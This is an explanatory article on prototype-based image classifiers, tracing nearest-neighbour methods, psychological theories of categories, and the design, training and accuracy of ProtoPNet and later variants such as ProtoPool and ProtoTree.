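# Prototype-based classifiers: how they explain decisions by similar examples, and the risks when the examples are people

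## Classifying by comparison with examples

A classifier is a program that assigns an input to one of several classes. It might sort photographs of birds by species, or loan applications into those to grant and those to refuse. A prototype-based classifier does this by measuring how closely the input resembles a set of stored examples. Most image classifiers are now neural networks, and an ordinary neural network gives no reason for its answer that a person could check. A prototype-based network returns an example with its answer. If it labels a bird "clay-colored sparrow", it can display all or part of a training photograph that the bird resembles, and it used that resemblance to calculate the answer.

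A neural network receives an image as a long list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the products and passes the sums through a simple nonlinear function. Training adjusts the weights, often millions of them, until the network's answers match the labels people gave the training images. The last layers represent the image as a shorter list of numbers, which can be treated as the coordinates of a point in the network's latent space. After training, images of the same class tend to lie close together in this space, but the coordinates rarely mean anything to a person. *Interpretable Machine Learning*, a survey by Rudin, Chen and colleagues (2021), describes a single unit in a standard network that responds strongly to both dining tables and Greek-style buildings. A person could read every number in such a network and still not know why it labelled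 a photograph "bedroom".

### Nearest neighbours

The simplest way to classify by comparison, called nearest-neighbour classification, is to keep every labelled case and give a new case the label of the closest one. Suppose a program has to tell lemons from oranges by width and length. It has six labelled fruit, and the new fruit is 6 cm wide and 8 cm long.

| Fruit | Width (cm) | Length (cm) | Distance to the new fruit |
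|---|---|---|---|
| Lemon A | 5 | 8 | 1.00 |
| Lemon B | 6 | 9 | 1.00 |
| Lemon C | 5 | 7 | 1.41 |
| Orange D | 6.5 | 8 | 0.50 |
| Orange E | 7 | 7 | 1.41 |
| Orange F | 8 | 8 | 2.00 |

Distance here is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared differences in width and length. The closest case is D, an oddly long orange, so a rule that uses only the nearest neighbour gives "orange". A vote among the three closest cases (D, A and B) gives "lemon".

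The result of a comparison depends on how distance is measured. Comparing photographs pixel by pixel works badly, so programs often measure distance in a latent space. Rudin and colleagues point out that this amounts to learning a new distance for the original images: d(x₁, x₂) = ‖φ(x₁) − φ(x₂)‖, where φ is the network's mapping from an image to its point in latent space. Training therefore determines which images count as similar, and a person may not see a likeness between two photographs that the network places close together.

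Keeping every case also has drawbacks. The program must compute many distances for each new input, and the nearest case may represent its class poorly, as orange D does.

### From every case to a few

Bien and Tibshirani (2011), in *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, look for a short list of cases that can represent a whole data set. They draw a ball of fixed radius around each candidate prototype, then seek a selection whose balls cover as many cases of the right class and as few of the wrong class as possible, using as few prototypes as possible. In the fruit example, with a radius of 1.45 cm, lemon A covers all the lemons and no orange, and orange E covers all three oranges. Lemon B is a bad choice because its ball includes orange D and misses lemon C. If the program keeps only A and E, the odd orange no longer affects the answer. The new fruit is 1.00 cm from lemon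 A and 1.41 cm from orange E, so the program classifies it as a lemon.

The method minimises the number of cases left uncovered, plus the number of times a prototype covers a case of another class, plus a small penalty λ for each prototype. Coverage here means the share of a class, or of a group within it, that lies close to at least one prototype.

Bien and Tibshirani tried the method on 7,291 images of handwritten digits from the US Postal Service. The most accurate selection misclassified 2.49% of new images, against 3.09% for nearest-neighbour classification with every image kept, but they caution that the 2.49% is optimistic because it is the best result from many settings. That selection kept 3,372 images, and each prototype after the first 458 covered only itself. Because all prototypes have the same radius, a varied class needs more of them than a uniform one. The method kept 493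 of the 1,194 zeros but only seven of the 1,005 ones, since people write "0" in more varied ways than "1".

A prototype chosen in this way is a whole case, so it doesn't show which of its features matter. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) addresses this with a statistical model that groups cases into clusters and describes each cluster by one real case and a list of defining features. In a collection of recipes, the model found a chili cluster whose prototype was "Generic Chili Recipe" and whose defining features were beer, chili powder and tomato. For a feature on the list, the model gives the prototype's value a prior weight of λ(1 + c) and any other value a weight of λ. With λ = 1 and c = 50, which Kim and colleagues used, the prototype's value starts with 51 times the weight of any other value. For features not on the list, all values start with equal weight. A single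 case can also draw on several prototypes, as a filmgoer may share one person's taste in horror and another's in action films.

Kim and colleagues also tested whether people understood the resulting clusters. Twenty-four participants matched recipes, shown only as ingredients, to clusters. They chose correctly 85.9% of the time when each cluster was represented by the ingredients of a prototype recipe, and 71.3% of the time when it was represented by the most characteristic ingredients according to a standard topic model. They took about as long in both conditions and expressed no clear preference, so they seem not to have noticed which format helped them more. The gain came from the whole example, because participants did not see the lists of defining features. The task measured whether people understood what a cluster contained, not whether they could spot the model's mistakes.

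### Two theories of categories

Psychologists had argued much earlier over the same choice between a summary and a collection of cases. In 1968 Michael Posner and Steven Keele proposed that people who see many members of a category form a prototype, an impression of the category's central tendency, and judge new items by how close they are to it. The evidence looked strong. After training on distorted versions of a pattern, people classify the original, which they have never seen, about as quickly and accurately as the versions they studied, and over several days they forget those versions faster than the original.

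Medin and Schaffer (1978), in *Context Theory of Classification Learning*, proposed that people could produce these results without a summary. In their theory, a new item reminds people of individual cases, or exemplars, that resemble it. The probability of placing the item in a category is its summed similarity to the remembered members of that category, divided by its summed similarity to all remembered cases. Similarity is a product over features, where a match contributes 1 and a mismatch contributes some number s between 0 and 1. One close match therefore counts for more than two moderate ones. If s is one half, an item that differs from one remembered case in a single feature and from another in three has a total similarity of s + s³, or 0.625, while an item that differs from both cases in two features has a total of 2s², or 0.5. In four experiments with geometric forms and schematic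 faces, this theory fitted people's judgements better than theories that add up the evidence from separate features, including prototype theory. Robert Nosofsky later extended it to features that vary continuously, with similarity falling as distance grows.

Eleanor Rosch, whose name is most often associated with prototypes, used the word in *Principles of Categorization* for the clearest cases of a category. People judge a robin, for instance, to be a better example of a bird than a penguin. She was more careful than the usual summary of her position suggests, calling talk of a single prototype "a convenient grammatical fiction" and denying that such findings settle how the mind stores a category. Her work with Carolyn Mervis showed that typical members share many attributes with their own category and few with its rivals. Bien and Tibshirani later wrote a similar condition into their sum.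 Rosch and Mervis also observed that in the laboratory studies with dot patterns and artificial faces, the experimenters had built the categories around a central tendency.

Nearest-neighbour classification corresponds to the exemplar theory because it stores individual cases and no summary. A classifier that stores one average point per class corresponds to the theory of Posner and Keele. Most classifiers that computer scientists call prototype-based fall between the two, storing several points per class, each close or identical to a real case. Psychology also has an intermediate theory, in which people hold several prototypes, or clusters of exemplars, for each category. *Relation between the Rational Model and the Context Model of Categorization* proves that this theory becomes Medin and Schaffer's in special cases where every cluster shrinks to a single exemplar.

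In a neural network, the prototype is a stored point in latent space, and the exemplar is the real training case, or patch of one, that a reader sees. The choice between an average and a real case affects what the reader sees. When Bien and Tibshirani compared averages of groups of digits with the images they had selected, the averages were blurrier and less varied.

### Built-in reasons and reasons added afterwards

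Researchers can also train a neural network as usual and then apply a second method to explain its decisions. They call the result a post-hoc explanation. They call a model inherently interpretable if its explanation consists of steps it actually uses to decide. This distinction concerns faithfulness, the degree to which an explanation matches what the model computed.

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) makes the best-known case for inherently interpretable models in fields such as medicine and criminal justice. Rudin argues that a post-hoc explanation cannot match the model everywhere, because if it did, it could replace the model. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong in one case out of ten, and the person affected cannot know whether theirs is that case. Even perfect agreement would not be enough, since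 two models can reach the same answers from different features. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary score used in US courts to predict whether a defendant will be arrested again. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simpler model to its scores, found that race mattered in the simpler model, and concluded that it mattered in COMPAS. But race is correlated with age and criminal history, and COMPAS may have used only those. Other post-hoc methods leave out too much. For example, a heat map of the pixels that influenced a decision can look the same for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute", so it doesn't show why the network chose one over the other.

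On data from Broward County, Florida, a three-rule model that predicts arrest within two years from age, sex and number of past offences had error rates similar to those of COMPAS, which uses more than 130 factors. Rudin uses this result to dispute the common view that opaque models are more accurate. She grants that interpretable models take more effort to build, and proposes that regulators forbid opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions wherever an interpretable one performs as well.

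Rudin's evidence on accuracy is strongest for tables of meaningful facts, such as age or prior arrests. For images she relies on prototype networks, several of which she helped to design, and less of the model is interpretable there. A reader can follow how the network uses distances in the latent space and weights to reach an answer, but the mapping from pixels to latent space is as opaque as in any other network. Rudin and colleagues concede that a person may be unable to follow that mapping, and they distinguish fully from partially interpretable models. They also say that an interpretable model lets its users decide whether to trust it, and that they may well decide not to.

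### The first deep prototype network

*Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2017) combined deep learning with case-based reasoning. Its network has an encoder, which compresses an image into a point in latent space, and a decoder, which turns such a point back into an image. For handwritten digits, the encoder reduces 784 pixels to 40 numbers. The network also learns the positions of 15 prototypes in the same space. To classify a digit, it computes the squared distance from the digit's point to each prototype, forms a weighted sum of the 15 distances for each class, and converts the ten sums into probabilities. Because the prototypes are points in latent space, the decoder can turn them into images too.

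Training minimises four quantities at once:

L = E + λR + λ₁R₁ + λ₂R₂

E measures classification errors, and R measures how badly the decoder reconstructs the training images. R₁ is the average squared distance from each prototype to its closest training image, and it keeps the prototypes realistic. R₂ is the average squared distance from each training image to its closest prototype, and it keeps a prototype near every image. Li and colleagues tested removing R₁ and R₂ in turn on images of cars seen from 11 angles. Without R₁ the decoded prototypes no longer looked like cars, and without R₂ several looked alike.

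The interpretable design lost almost no accuracy on digits, reaching 99.22% compared with 99.23% for an ordinary network of similar size. On the cars it reached 93.5%, compared with 94.2% without the interpretable parts.

Li and colleagues follow one handwritten 6 through the calculation. Three of the prototypes look like a 6, and they lie at distances of 0.15, 0.29 and 0.41 from the new image. The next closest, which looks like a 0, lies at 0.70. The network gives "6" a probability of 99.99%, largely by ruling out the other digits. The learned weights act as penalties. Distance from the 0 prototype takes about 18 points off the score for "0", while distance from the three 6 prototypes takes only about 9 points off the score for "6". All 15 distances affect the answer, so a display of the closest match leaves most of them out. One prototype is harder to interpret because it looks like a 2,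 yet its weights tie it more strongly to 7 and 8. Li and colleagues claim only that their model lets a user "partially trace" the path to a decision.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) report in *This Looks Like That* that this design's decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when it learns from natural images. The explanation depends on the decoder's picture because a learned prototype need not match any real image. Without a recognisable picture, the reader has only a list of numbers. Each prototype also represented an entire image, so a bird with one species' head and another's wings had no good match. Chen and colleagues responded with ProtoPNet, a network that drops the decoder and compares parts of a photograph with patches of real training photographs.

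The explanations became easy to look at once real patches replaced drawings. It is less clear whether the similarity a reader sees is the one the network measured, or whether seeing it helps them predict or correct the network's decisions. When the stored examples are people rather than digits, recipes or sparrows, as when a classifier compares a patient or loan applicant with others, someone has to represent each class, someone else has to accept the resemblance as a reason for the decision, and a stranger may recognise the person in the example.

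## How a prototype network reaches a decision

ProtoPNet identifies a bird by adding up points. Each of its prototypes, called a prototypical part, represents a piece of a bird, such as the head or a wing. A species gets points when part of the photograph lies close to one of that species' prototypes in latent space, and the network chooses the species with the most points. Chen and colleagues developed ProtoPNet on CUB-200-2011, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species that researchers still use to compare prototype networks.

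### From photograph to class score

The photograph, at 224 by 224 pixels, passes through a convolutional network, a type of neural network that applies the same small sets of weights at every position in an image. The output therefore keeps a rough record of where each feature was. Chen and colleagues took this network's layers, known as the backbone, from the standard image classifiers VGG, ResNet and DenseNet, which had already been trained to classify ImageNet, a large collection of everyday photographs. They then added two small layers on top.

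The output is a 7 by 7 grid. Each cell corresponds roughly to a 32 by 32 pixel square of the photograph and holds a list of 128, 256 or 512 numbers, depending on the version, all between 0 and 1. This list, called a latent patch, is the network's description of that region.

A prototype is a list of the same length as a patch, so the network can measure the distance between them. ProtoPNet has ten prototypes for each species, 2,000 in all. For each of the 49 patches z and each prototype p, it computes the squared distance d² = ‖z − p‖², or 98,000 distances per photograph. Code in *Similarity or distance?*, a programming forum thread, shows how to compute them quickly by expanding the square into ‖z‖² − 2z·p + ‖p‖² and using an ordinary convolution to calculate the middle term for every patch and prototype at once.

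The network next turns each distance into a similarity score:

s = log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

The logarithm is the natural one, and ε is a small constant. According to *This Looks Like Those* (2023), ε prevents numerical overflow, since a patch identical to the prototype would otherwise cause a division by zero. The score is highest when the distance is zero and falls towards zero as the distance grows. *Pixel-Grounded Prototypical Part Networks* (2023) rewrites the formula as log(1/(d² + ε) + 1) to reduce rounding errors. This version also makes it easier to see that halving the squared distance adds about 0.7 to the score when a patch is close to the prototype but not almost identical to it.

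Each prototype now has 49 scores, one for each cell of the grid, and the network keeps only the highest. A prototype of a head can therefore match a head anywhere in the photograph, and a single patch can be the best match for several prototypes.

For each of the 200 species, the last layer multiplies the 2,000 remaining scores by a separate set of weights and adds the products, so it has 400,000 weights in total. The sum for a species is its class score. A standard function called softmax then converts the 200 class scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The ratio between two species' probabilities depends only on the difference between their class scores. A species that scores one point higher than another gets about 2.7 times its probability, and a species that scores two points higher gets about 7.4 times.

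### The red-bellied woodpecker

Chen and colleagues follow a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker through these steps. One prototype for that species is the head of a bird in a training photograph. Its closest match in the new photograph is the bird's head, with a similarity score of 6.499. Another prototype, a wing, best matches the new bird's wing, with a score of 4.392. If both weights are 1, these two prototypes add 10.891 points to the species' total, and its other eight prototypes add theirs. The network calculates totals for the other 199 species in the same way and correctly answers "red-bellied woodpecker".

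The formula can also be used to calculate a distance from a score. The table gives these distances for the woodpecker and for a clay-colored sparrow whose head Chen and colleagues compare with head prototypes of two species. The calculations use an assumed ε of 0.0001.

| Match | Similarity score | Squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Identical patch | 9.210 | 0 |
| Woodpecker's head, own species | 6.499 | 0.0014 |
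| Woodpecker's wing, own species | 4.392 | 0.012 |
| Sparrow's head, own species | 3.954 | 0.019 |
| Sparrow's head, Brewer's sparrow | 1.447 | 0.31 |
| A distant patch | 0.095 | 10 |

A smaller ε would hardly change the distances for the four bird matches, but it would raise the highest possible score. The squared distance from the woodpecker's wing to its prototype is almost nine times the head's, yet the wing's score is about two thirds as high. All four matches are very close. If each patch has 128 numbers, a squared distance of 0.0014 means the head and its prototype typically differ by about 0.003 in each number, on a scale from 0 to 1.

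The upper end of the similarity scale depends on ε, so 6.499 is not a score out of ten. A score of 3 also doesn't indicate half as much similarity as a score of 6 in any sense that a person would recognise.

### How training arranges the latent space

The distances are useful only if patches from the same species end up close together. Training aims for this in three stages. In the first, the program adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, in many small steps, to reduce

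L = CrsEnt + λ₁ Clst + λ₂ Sep

where λ₁ and λ₂ set how much the second and third terms count.

CrsEnt is the cross-entropy, the usual penalty for wrong answers. For each training photograph, it is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network assigns to the correct species. The penalty is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 4.61 when it is 1%.

Clst is the cluster cost. For each photograph, the program finds the smallest squared distance between any of the 49 patches and any of the ten prototypes of the bird's species, then averages these distances over all photographs. Reducing the average pulls at least one patch of every photograph towards a prototype of the right species.

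Sep, the separation cost, uses the smallest squared distance between any patch and any of the 1,990 prototypes of other species. It has a minus sign, so the total falls as this distance grows, and training pushes patches away from those prototypes. Suppose a photograph's smallest squared distance is 0.05 to a prototype of its own species and 0.08 to a prototype of another species. The photograph then contributes 0.05 to the cluster cost and −0.08 to the separation cost.

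The earlier network of Li and colleagues also pulled images towards their nearest prototype, but regardless of class and without a push. With the push, a prototype is useful when it captures something that one species has and the others lack. This suits identifying birds, but if the classes were groups of people, the push would favour whatever sets a group apart over what its members mostly have in common.

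The network is trained with only the species name for each photograph, without labels for parts such as heads or wings. Its prototypes come to represent these parts because they help to tell species apart. Chen and colleagues show some successful prototypes. The patches closest to one are all heads of black-footed albatrosses, and those closest to another are all yellow stripes on the wings of golden-winged warblers. But both costs use only the smallest distance, so a photograph can satisfy the cluster cost with a single good match. Neither cost requires the ten prototypes of a species to differ from one another.

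It is also uncertain how well the two costs work. In the appendix to *Cosine Similarity is Almost All You Need*, Moffett, Willard and colleagues (2026) trained ProtoPNet with many settings and compared how close the prototypes were to images of their own class and to images of other classes. A ratio above 1 would mean that own-class images tended to be closer. With the original distance measure, the ratio at the end of the first stage was often between 0.5 and 0.7. This is partly because each image has one correct class and many incorrect ones, so a close match among the incorrect ones is easy to find. Still, a given network may fall well short of the tidy clusters that the costs are meant to produce.

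During this stage, the last layer's weights stay fixed. A prototype has a weight of 1 for its own species and −0.5 for every other. In the sparrow example, the match with the clay-colored sparrow's head adds 3.954 points to that species and takes 1.977 from Brewer's sparrow. The match with the Brewer's head adds 1.447 points to Brewer's sparrow and takes 0.724 from the clay-colored sparrow. Together, these two prototypes put the clay-colored sparrow, the correct species, 3.76 points ahead.

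Chen and colleagues give the negative weights an important role: a photograph that comes too close to another species' prototype loses points for its own. The effect is smaller than it sounds. Let S be the sum of a species' own ten scores and T the sum of all 2,000. The class score is then

S − 0.5(T − S) = 1.5S − 0.5T

T is the same for every species, so it cancels out in the softmax. With these weights, the species with the highest S always wins, as it would if the negative weights were zero. The negative weights only make the differences between the species' scores one and a half times as large.

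### Projection onto real patches

After the first stage, a prototype may not match any photograph, and ProtoPNet has no decoder to turn it into an image. Projection solves this by replacing each prototype with the closest latent patch from all training photographs of the same species. The corresponding part of the photograph can then serve as the prototype's exemplar. The *ProtoPNet* code package released by Chen, Li and colleagues trains the network on altered copies of the photographs but projects onto the originals, so the exemplar always comes from an unaltered photograph.

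Several prototypes can end up matched to the same image patch. In the most accurate tenth of their bird networks, Moffett and colleagues found that 63% to 82% of the prototypes remained distinct with the original distance measure, depending on the backbone. A network that starts with ten prototypes per species may therefore end with six to eight distinct ones on average, some of them counted more than once in the class score. Many published networks have fewer distinct prototypes than their descriptions suggest, because earlier papers usually reported the starting number.

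Projection also changes the classifier. Moving the prototypes changes every distance, so an answer that was right before may be wrong afterwards. Chen and colleagues prove that a correct answer stays correct if the prototypes move only a little, each prototype's closest patch in the photograph stays the same, and the correct species leads every other by a large enough margin.

The required margin follows from their formula. In the worst case, projection lowers the score of the correct species by

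Δ = m log((1 + δ)(2 − δ))

and raises a rival's score by the same amount, so the lead has to be at least 2Δ. Here m is the number of prototypes per class, and δ is a number between 0 and 1 that also determines how far the prototypes may move. Whatever δ is, the product (1 + δ)(2 − δ) is greater than 2. With ten prototypes per class, the lead must therefore exceed 20 × log 2, or about 13.9 points. A species with that lead receives 2²⁰ times the probability of the runner-up, which is more than a million to one.

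Even this margin is enough only if the prototypes barely move, because the permitted movement shrinks to zero as δ approaches 0. The theorem lets prototypes of rival species move furthest when δ is about 0.44. Each may then move by roughly a fifth of its distance from the photograph's closest patch, less a small allowance for ε, but the required lead rises to 16.2 points. Prototypes of the correct species may also move by a fifth of their distance. For a match as close as the woodpecker's head, that is less than 0.01, so a prototype that matches very well has almost no room to move.

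The guarantee is loose because it allows for all ten prototypes of the correct species and all ten of the rival shifting by the maximum in the harmful direction. Even so, photographs that are easy to classify may well meet the condition. A lead of 14 points requires the correct species' ten prototypes to outscore the rival's by an average of 1.4 points each, and the two heads in the sparrow example already differ by 2.5. Photographs in which two similar species are nearly tied cannot meet the condition, and their labels are the most likely to change.

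The theorem also assumes that the weights in the last layer are 1 and 0. At the first projection they are still 1 and −0.5, but this makes no difference because both sets rank the species in the same order. However, the program can repeat the whole cycle, and by the second projection it has trained the weights individually, which the theorem doesn't cover. In practice, the network's accuracy after projection depends more on the further training that follows than on the theorem's guarantee.

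### Training the last layer

In the final stage, the program fixes the backbone and the prototypes and adjusts only the weights of the last layer. It minimizes the cross-entropy plus a penalty on the size of every weight between a prototype and a species other than its own. The penalty drives most of these weights from −0.5 to nearly zero. Because everything else is fixed, the problem is convex, so the search cannot get stuck in a false minimum.

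Chen and colleagues want the weights near zero to keep the explanation clear. A negative weight adds an argument like "this bird belongs to one species because it doesn't look like another". Such arguments are harder to follow than a list of resemblances, and the 1,990 prototypes from other species could produce a great many of them.

In *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks*, Schlinge, Meinert and Atzmueller (2025) rebuilt ProtoPNet and found that the penalty did not work with a starting value of −0.5, so they started those weights at 0. After training on birds, 99.3% of all 400,000 weights were close to zero, leaving about 2,800. There was about one negative weight for every four positive ones. Training had thus added some negative arguments, presumably because they improved accuracy.

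They also found that, on average, 1,348 of the 2,000 prototypes scored at least a tenth as high as the top-scoring prototype for a given photograph. Most of these contribute to only one species, and ten prototypes account for most of any one species' points. A full explanation of why one species outscored the other 199 would be far longer than the few matches a display usually shows.

Some prototypes represent background, such as foliage or water. Chen and colleagues observe that the patches closest to such a prototype usually come from several species, so a program can detect and remove it. Schlinge and colleagues removed about 108 prototypes this way, and accuracy on birds fell from 70.2% to 69.1%. They conclude that the removed prototypes still mattered to the decision. But the drop is smaller than the variation between their training runs, so the bird result alone is weak evidence for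 this conclusion.

### Drawing a prototype as a rectangle

The projected prototype is a cell in a 7 by 7 grid. To show it to the reader as a piece of a photograph, the program runs the source photograph through the network again and computes the prototype's similarity score for all 49 cells. It enlarges this map of scores to the size of the photograph by interpolation, which gives a smooth heat map. It then draws the smallest rectangle that contains every pixel with a value at or above the 95th percentile. The program also draws a rectangle around the matching region of a new photograph, using that photograph's heat map.

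The percentile largely determines the rectangle's size. Five per cent of a 224 by 224 image is about 2,500 pixels, the area of a 50 by 50 square, so the rectangle can't be much smaller than that even if the network responded to a single feather. It can be larger if the highest values lie in two separate places. Its edges are a drawing convention and don't mark the limits of what the network used.

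Schlinge and colleagues also point out that enlarging the map assumes each cell still describes the region of the photograph at the same position, although the backbone's many layers may have mixed in information from elsewhere. For their own pictures, they instead trace the similarity score back through the layers to the pixels. A misplaced rectangle affects only the explanation, because the classifier does not use the rectangle to compute its answer.

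### Accuracy on birds, then and now

Chen and colleagues compared each version of ProtoPNet with a plain network with the same backbone, trained on the same photographs, all cropped to the bird. The results are in per cent, averaged over three runs.

| Backbone | ProtoPNet | Plain network |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 76.1 | 74.6 |
| VGG19 | 78.0 | 75.1 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2 | 82.3 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0 | 81.5 |
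| DenseNet-121 | 80.2 | 80.5 |
| DenseNet-161 | 80.1 | 82.2 |

The prototypes raised accuracy with the two older VGG backbones and lowered it by up to 3.5 percentage points with the others. Chen and colleagues could recover the loss by adding the class scores of several networks. Three ProtoPNets combined reached 84.8% accuracy, close to the 85.1% of one of the strongest plain networks of the time that also used cropped images. The combined network's explanation is still a list of matches, but each species now has 30 prototypes. A fair comparison would also have combined three plain networks, since that usually raises accuracy too.

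Cropping the photographs made the task easier, raising the accuracy of three ProtoPNets by between four and six percentage points. On whole photographs, the ProtoPNets with VGG19, DenseNet-121 and DenseNet-161 reached 72.7%, 74.4% and 75.7%, and the three combined reached 80.8%.

These figures are now mainly of historical interest, and later results for the same design vary widely. In 2025, Schlinge and colleagues obtained 70.2%, one of the lowest results. They used cropped photographs and a ResNet-50 backbone, but they did not use the test photographs to make any choices about training, because choosing a network by its test results overstates its accuracy. They also say they expected lower accuracy because their training differed from the original procedure.

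Moffett and colleagues report much higher figures for 2026. ProtoPNet with the original squared distance reached 84.5% with a ResNet-50 first trained on iNaturalist, a collection of wildlife photographs. It reached 86.5% when they replaced the distance with cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their magnitudes. With other backbones the results were lower but the gain was larger, from 69.2% to 78.6% with DenseNet-161 and from 69.2% to 73.4% with VGG-19. They also found that the original distance makes the network very sensitive to its training settings, which may partly explain why results differ between laboratories.

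With the design and the distance unchanged, accuracy ranged from 69.2% to 84.5% depending on the backbone and its pretraining. That difference is larger than the gains researchers have reported for most new prototype designs over the original. *This Looks Better than That* (2024) had already drawn this conclusion from careful tuning of the original network, and suggested that researchers may have credited recent gains to the wrong cause.

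Newer designs have nevertheless closed the accuracy gap with plain networks. In *OPAL*, Carretero, Angulo and colleagues (2026) fix the prototypes in advance as perpendicular directions in latent space and train the backbone to fit them, without projection. Their network reached 85.6% on birds, compared with 84.2% for a plain network with the same backbone. With a larger backbone, it reached 86.9%. They list 79.2% for ProtoPNet, the same figure Chen and colleagues reported years earlier with ResNet-34, so it probably doesn't show how accurate ProtoPNet would be with a modern backbone. *Diverse by Design* (2026) keeps ten prototypes per species and a DenseNet-161 backbone and reaches 81.7%, only slightly more than ProtoPNet's original 80.1% on cropped images.

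Comparing accuracy between papers requires care even when they use the same data set. The plain ResNet-152 reached 81.5% in Chen and colleagues' experiments but 76.0% in those of Carretero and colleagues, who trained it differently. Comparisons within a single paper are safest, and in those a prototype network in 2026 can be at least as accurate on birds as a plain one.

### Which steps a reader can check

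ProtoPNet is inherently interpretable in the sense that a reader can repeat its calculation from the similarity scores onwards and confirm where each prototype came from. To repeat the calculation, they multiply each score by its weight, add up the products for each species and check that the network named the species with the highest total. To confirm a prototype's origin, they run its source photograph through the network. One patch must lie at a distance of zero from the prototype and receive the highest possible score.

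A reader still cannot follow the steps before the scores, in which the backbone turns a region of the photograph into numbers. They could measure the lemons and oranges and see that the fruit differed in width, but here they can learn only that two patches are 0.0014 apart, not in what respect they are alike. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) found that a high score can depend on hue, texture or contrast, and a reader cannot tell which from the two rectangles. *This Looks Like That... Does it?* (2021) shows that the network can rate patches as similar when they do not look similar to a person.

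In one mistake that Moffett and colleagues illustrate, their most accurate network with cosine similarity labelled a chipping sparrow as a tree sparrow. The display shows that the network matched a patch on the bird's breast with a pattern on a tree sparrow's wing, both light brown and diagonal. A reader can see that these are different parts of the body, and can trace the points that the match gave to the wrong species. Moffett and colleagues inferred from the two pictures that the colour and slant caused the match, which the display itself does not show.

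## Other designs, from shared parts to language models

Most later designs still compare patches of an image with stored prototypes, as ProtoPNet does, but change which classes may use a prototype, how the matches lead to a decision, or what a prototype can look like. *This looks like what?* (Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues, 2025) surveys 53 of these papers, selected from 1,395 that cite ProtoPNet and published between 2019 and 2025 in 17 leading venues. Forty-two are about images and two about text. The count for text is probably low because the venues do not include the ACL conference, which published ProtoLens, one of the text classifiers described below.

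The number of papers per year rose until 2023 and then fell. Part of the fall is due to the survey's collection including five earlier surveys, four of them from 2023. Elhadri and colleagues also suggest that unsolved problems have slowed the field. They sorted these problems into four groups and found no paper that addresses the fourth, safety and use in practice. That result depends partly on their sorting, because they listed ProtoPDebug, which lets people flag misleading prototypes, under the quality of prototypes.

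### Sharing prototypes between classes

ProtoPNet gives every species its own ten prototypes, although many species have yellow feathers or a pale belly. Its training also pushes the prototypes of different species apart, so two prototypes that show the same feature can end up far from each other in latent space. ProtoPShare, which Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2020) introduced in *ProtoPShare*, merges such duplicates after ordinary training. Since distance in latent space doesn't reveal them, the program compares the scores that two prototypes p and q receive on the training photographs:

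similarity(p, q) = 1 / Σ (g(x, p) − g(x, q))²

Here g(x, p) is the highest similarity score of prototype p anywhere in photograph x, and the sum runs over all training photographs. Two prototypes count as duplicates if they score high on the same photographs and low on the same photographs. The program merges the most similar pairs, lets both species use the surviving prototype, retrains the last layer and repeats. In one case it merged 18 prototypes from 17 species into a single prototype of a belly brighter than the wings.

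ProtoPNet's pruning is meant to remove background prototypes, but it tends to delete any prototype whose closest patches come from several species. Rymarczyk and colleagues examined the removed prototypes and found that around 30% showed meaningful parts.

ProtoPool, which Rymarczyk, Struski and colleagues (2021) describe in *Interpretable Image Classification with Differentiable Prototypes Assignment*, shares prototypes from the start. It has a pool of 202 prototypes for 200 bird species, and each species has ten slots that are filled from this pool. At first, every prototype has the same probability of filling a given slot, about 0.5%. Training shifts nearly all of the probability for each slot to one prototype, and a penalty discourages using the same prototype in two slots of one species.

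ProtoPool also changes the similarity score by subtracting a prototype's average score over the photograph from its highest score. A prototype that matches the whole photograph equally well, as one of foliage might, therefore gets a low score. The change barely affected accuracy (85.5% with it, 85.3% without).

The table gives the bird results that Rymarczyk and colleagues report for these designs and for ProtoTree, which the next part describes. The ProtoPNet figures are for pruned networks.

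| Backbone | Design | Prototypes | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-34 | ProtoPNet | 1,655 | 79.5 |
| ResNet-34 | ProtoPShare | 400 | 74.7 |
| ResNet-34 | ProtoPool | 202 | 80.3 |
| ResNet-152 | ProtoPNet | 1,734 | 78.6 |
| ResNet-152 | ProtoPShare | 1,000 | 73.6 |
| ResNet-152 | ProtoPool | 202 | 81.5 |
| ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | ProtoTree | 202 | 82.2 |
| ResNet-50 (iNaturalist) | ProtoPool | 202 | 85.5 |

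ProtoPShare is about five percentage points less accurate than ProtoPNet. Merging prototypes still works better than starting with few, since a ProtoPNet trained with only 400 reached 72.6% accuracy. ProtoPool uses roughly an eighth as many prototypes as ProtoPNet without losing accuracy.

Sharing makes the full set of prototypes easier to inspect, but it can make a single explanation less direct. The exemplar for a shared prototype can come from any species that uses it, so an explanation for a Wilson's warbler may show the feathers of a prothonotary warbler. In one ProtoPool example, these two species share four prototypes of yellow feathers and each have three of their own. If the shared prototypes have the same weights for both species, they add the same number of points to each, so only the unshared prototypes can explain why one species scored higher than the other.

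### Decision paths and scoring sheets

ProtoTree, the design in *Neural Prototype Trees for Interpretable Fine-grained Image Recognition* (2020), replaces the weighted sum with a decision tree. At each fork, the program takes one branch if a prototype is present in the photograph and the other if it isn't. The endpoint it reaches gives the species. A tree with 202 forks has 203 endpoints, so a path takes about eight checks if the tree is balanced. A person can read all of these checks, but could hardly read the hundreds of matches that contribute to a ProtoPNet score.

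A single path through the tree is short, but one wrong turn near the top can rule out the correct species. When a model sums its matches instead, other matches can compensate for a wrong one. ProtoTree was 3.3 percentage points less accurate than ProtoPool with the same backbone and number of prototypes. Combining five trees raised its accuracy from 82.2% to 87.2%, but gave the reader five paths to follow.

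A path can also consist mostly of "no" answers. Rymarczyk and colleagues give the example of a bird that the tree classifies as a sparrow because it has no red feathers, no long beak and no wide wings. Many other species also lack these features, as do objects that aren't birds. The explanation accurately describes the calculation, but it doesn't show the reader a similarity to check.

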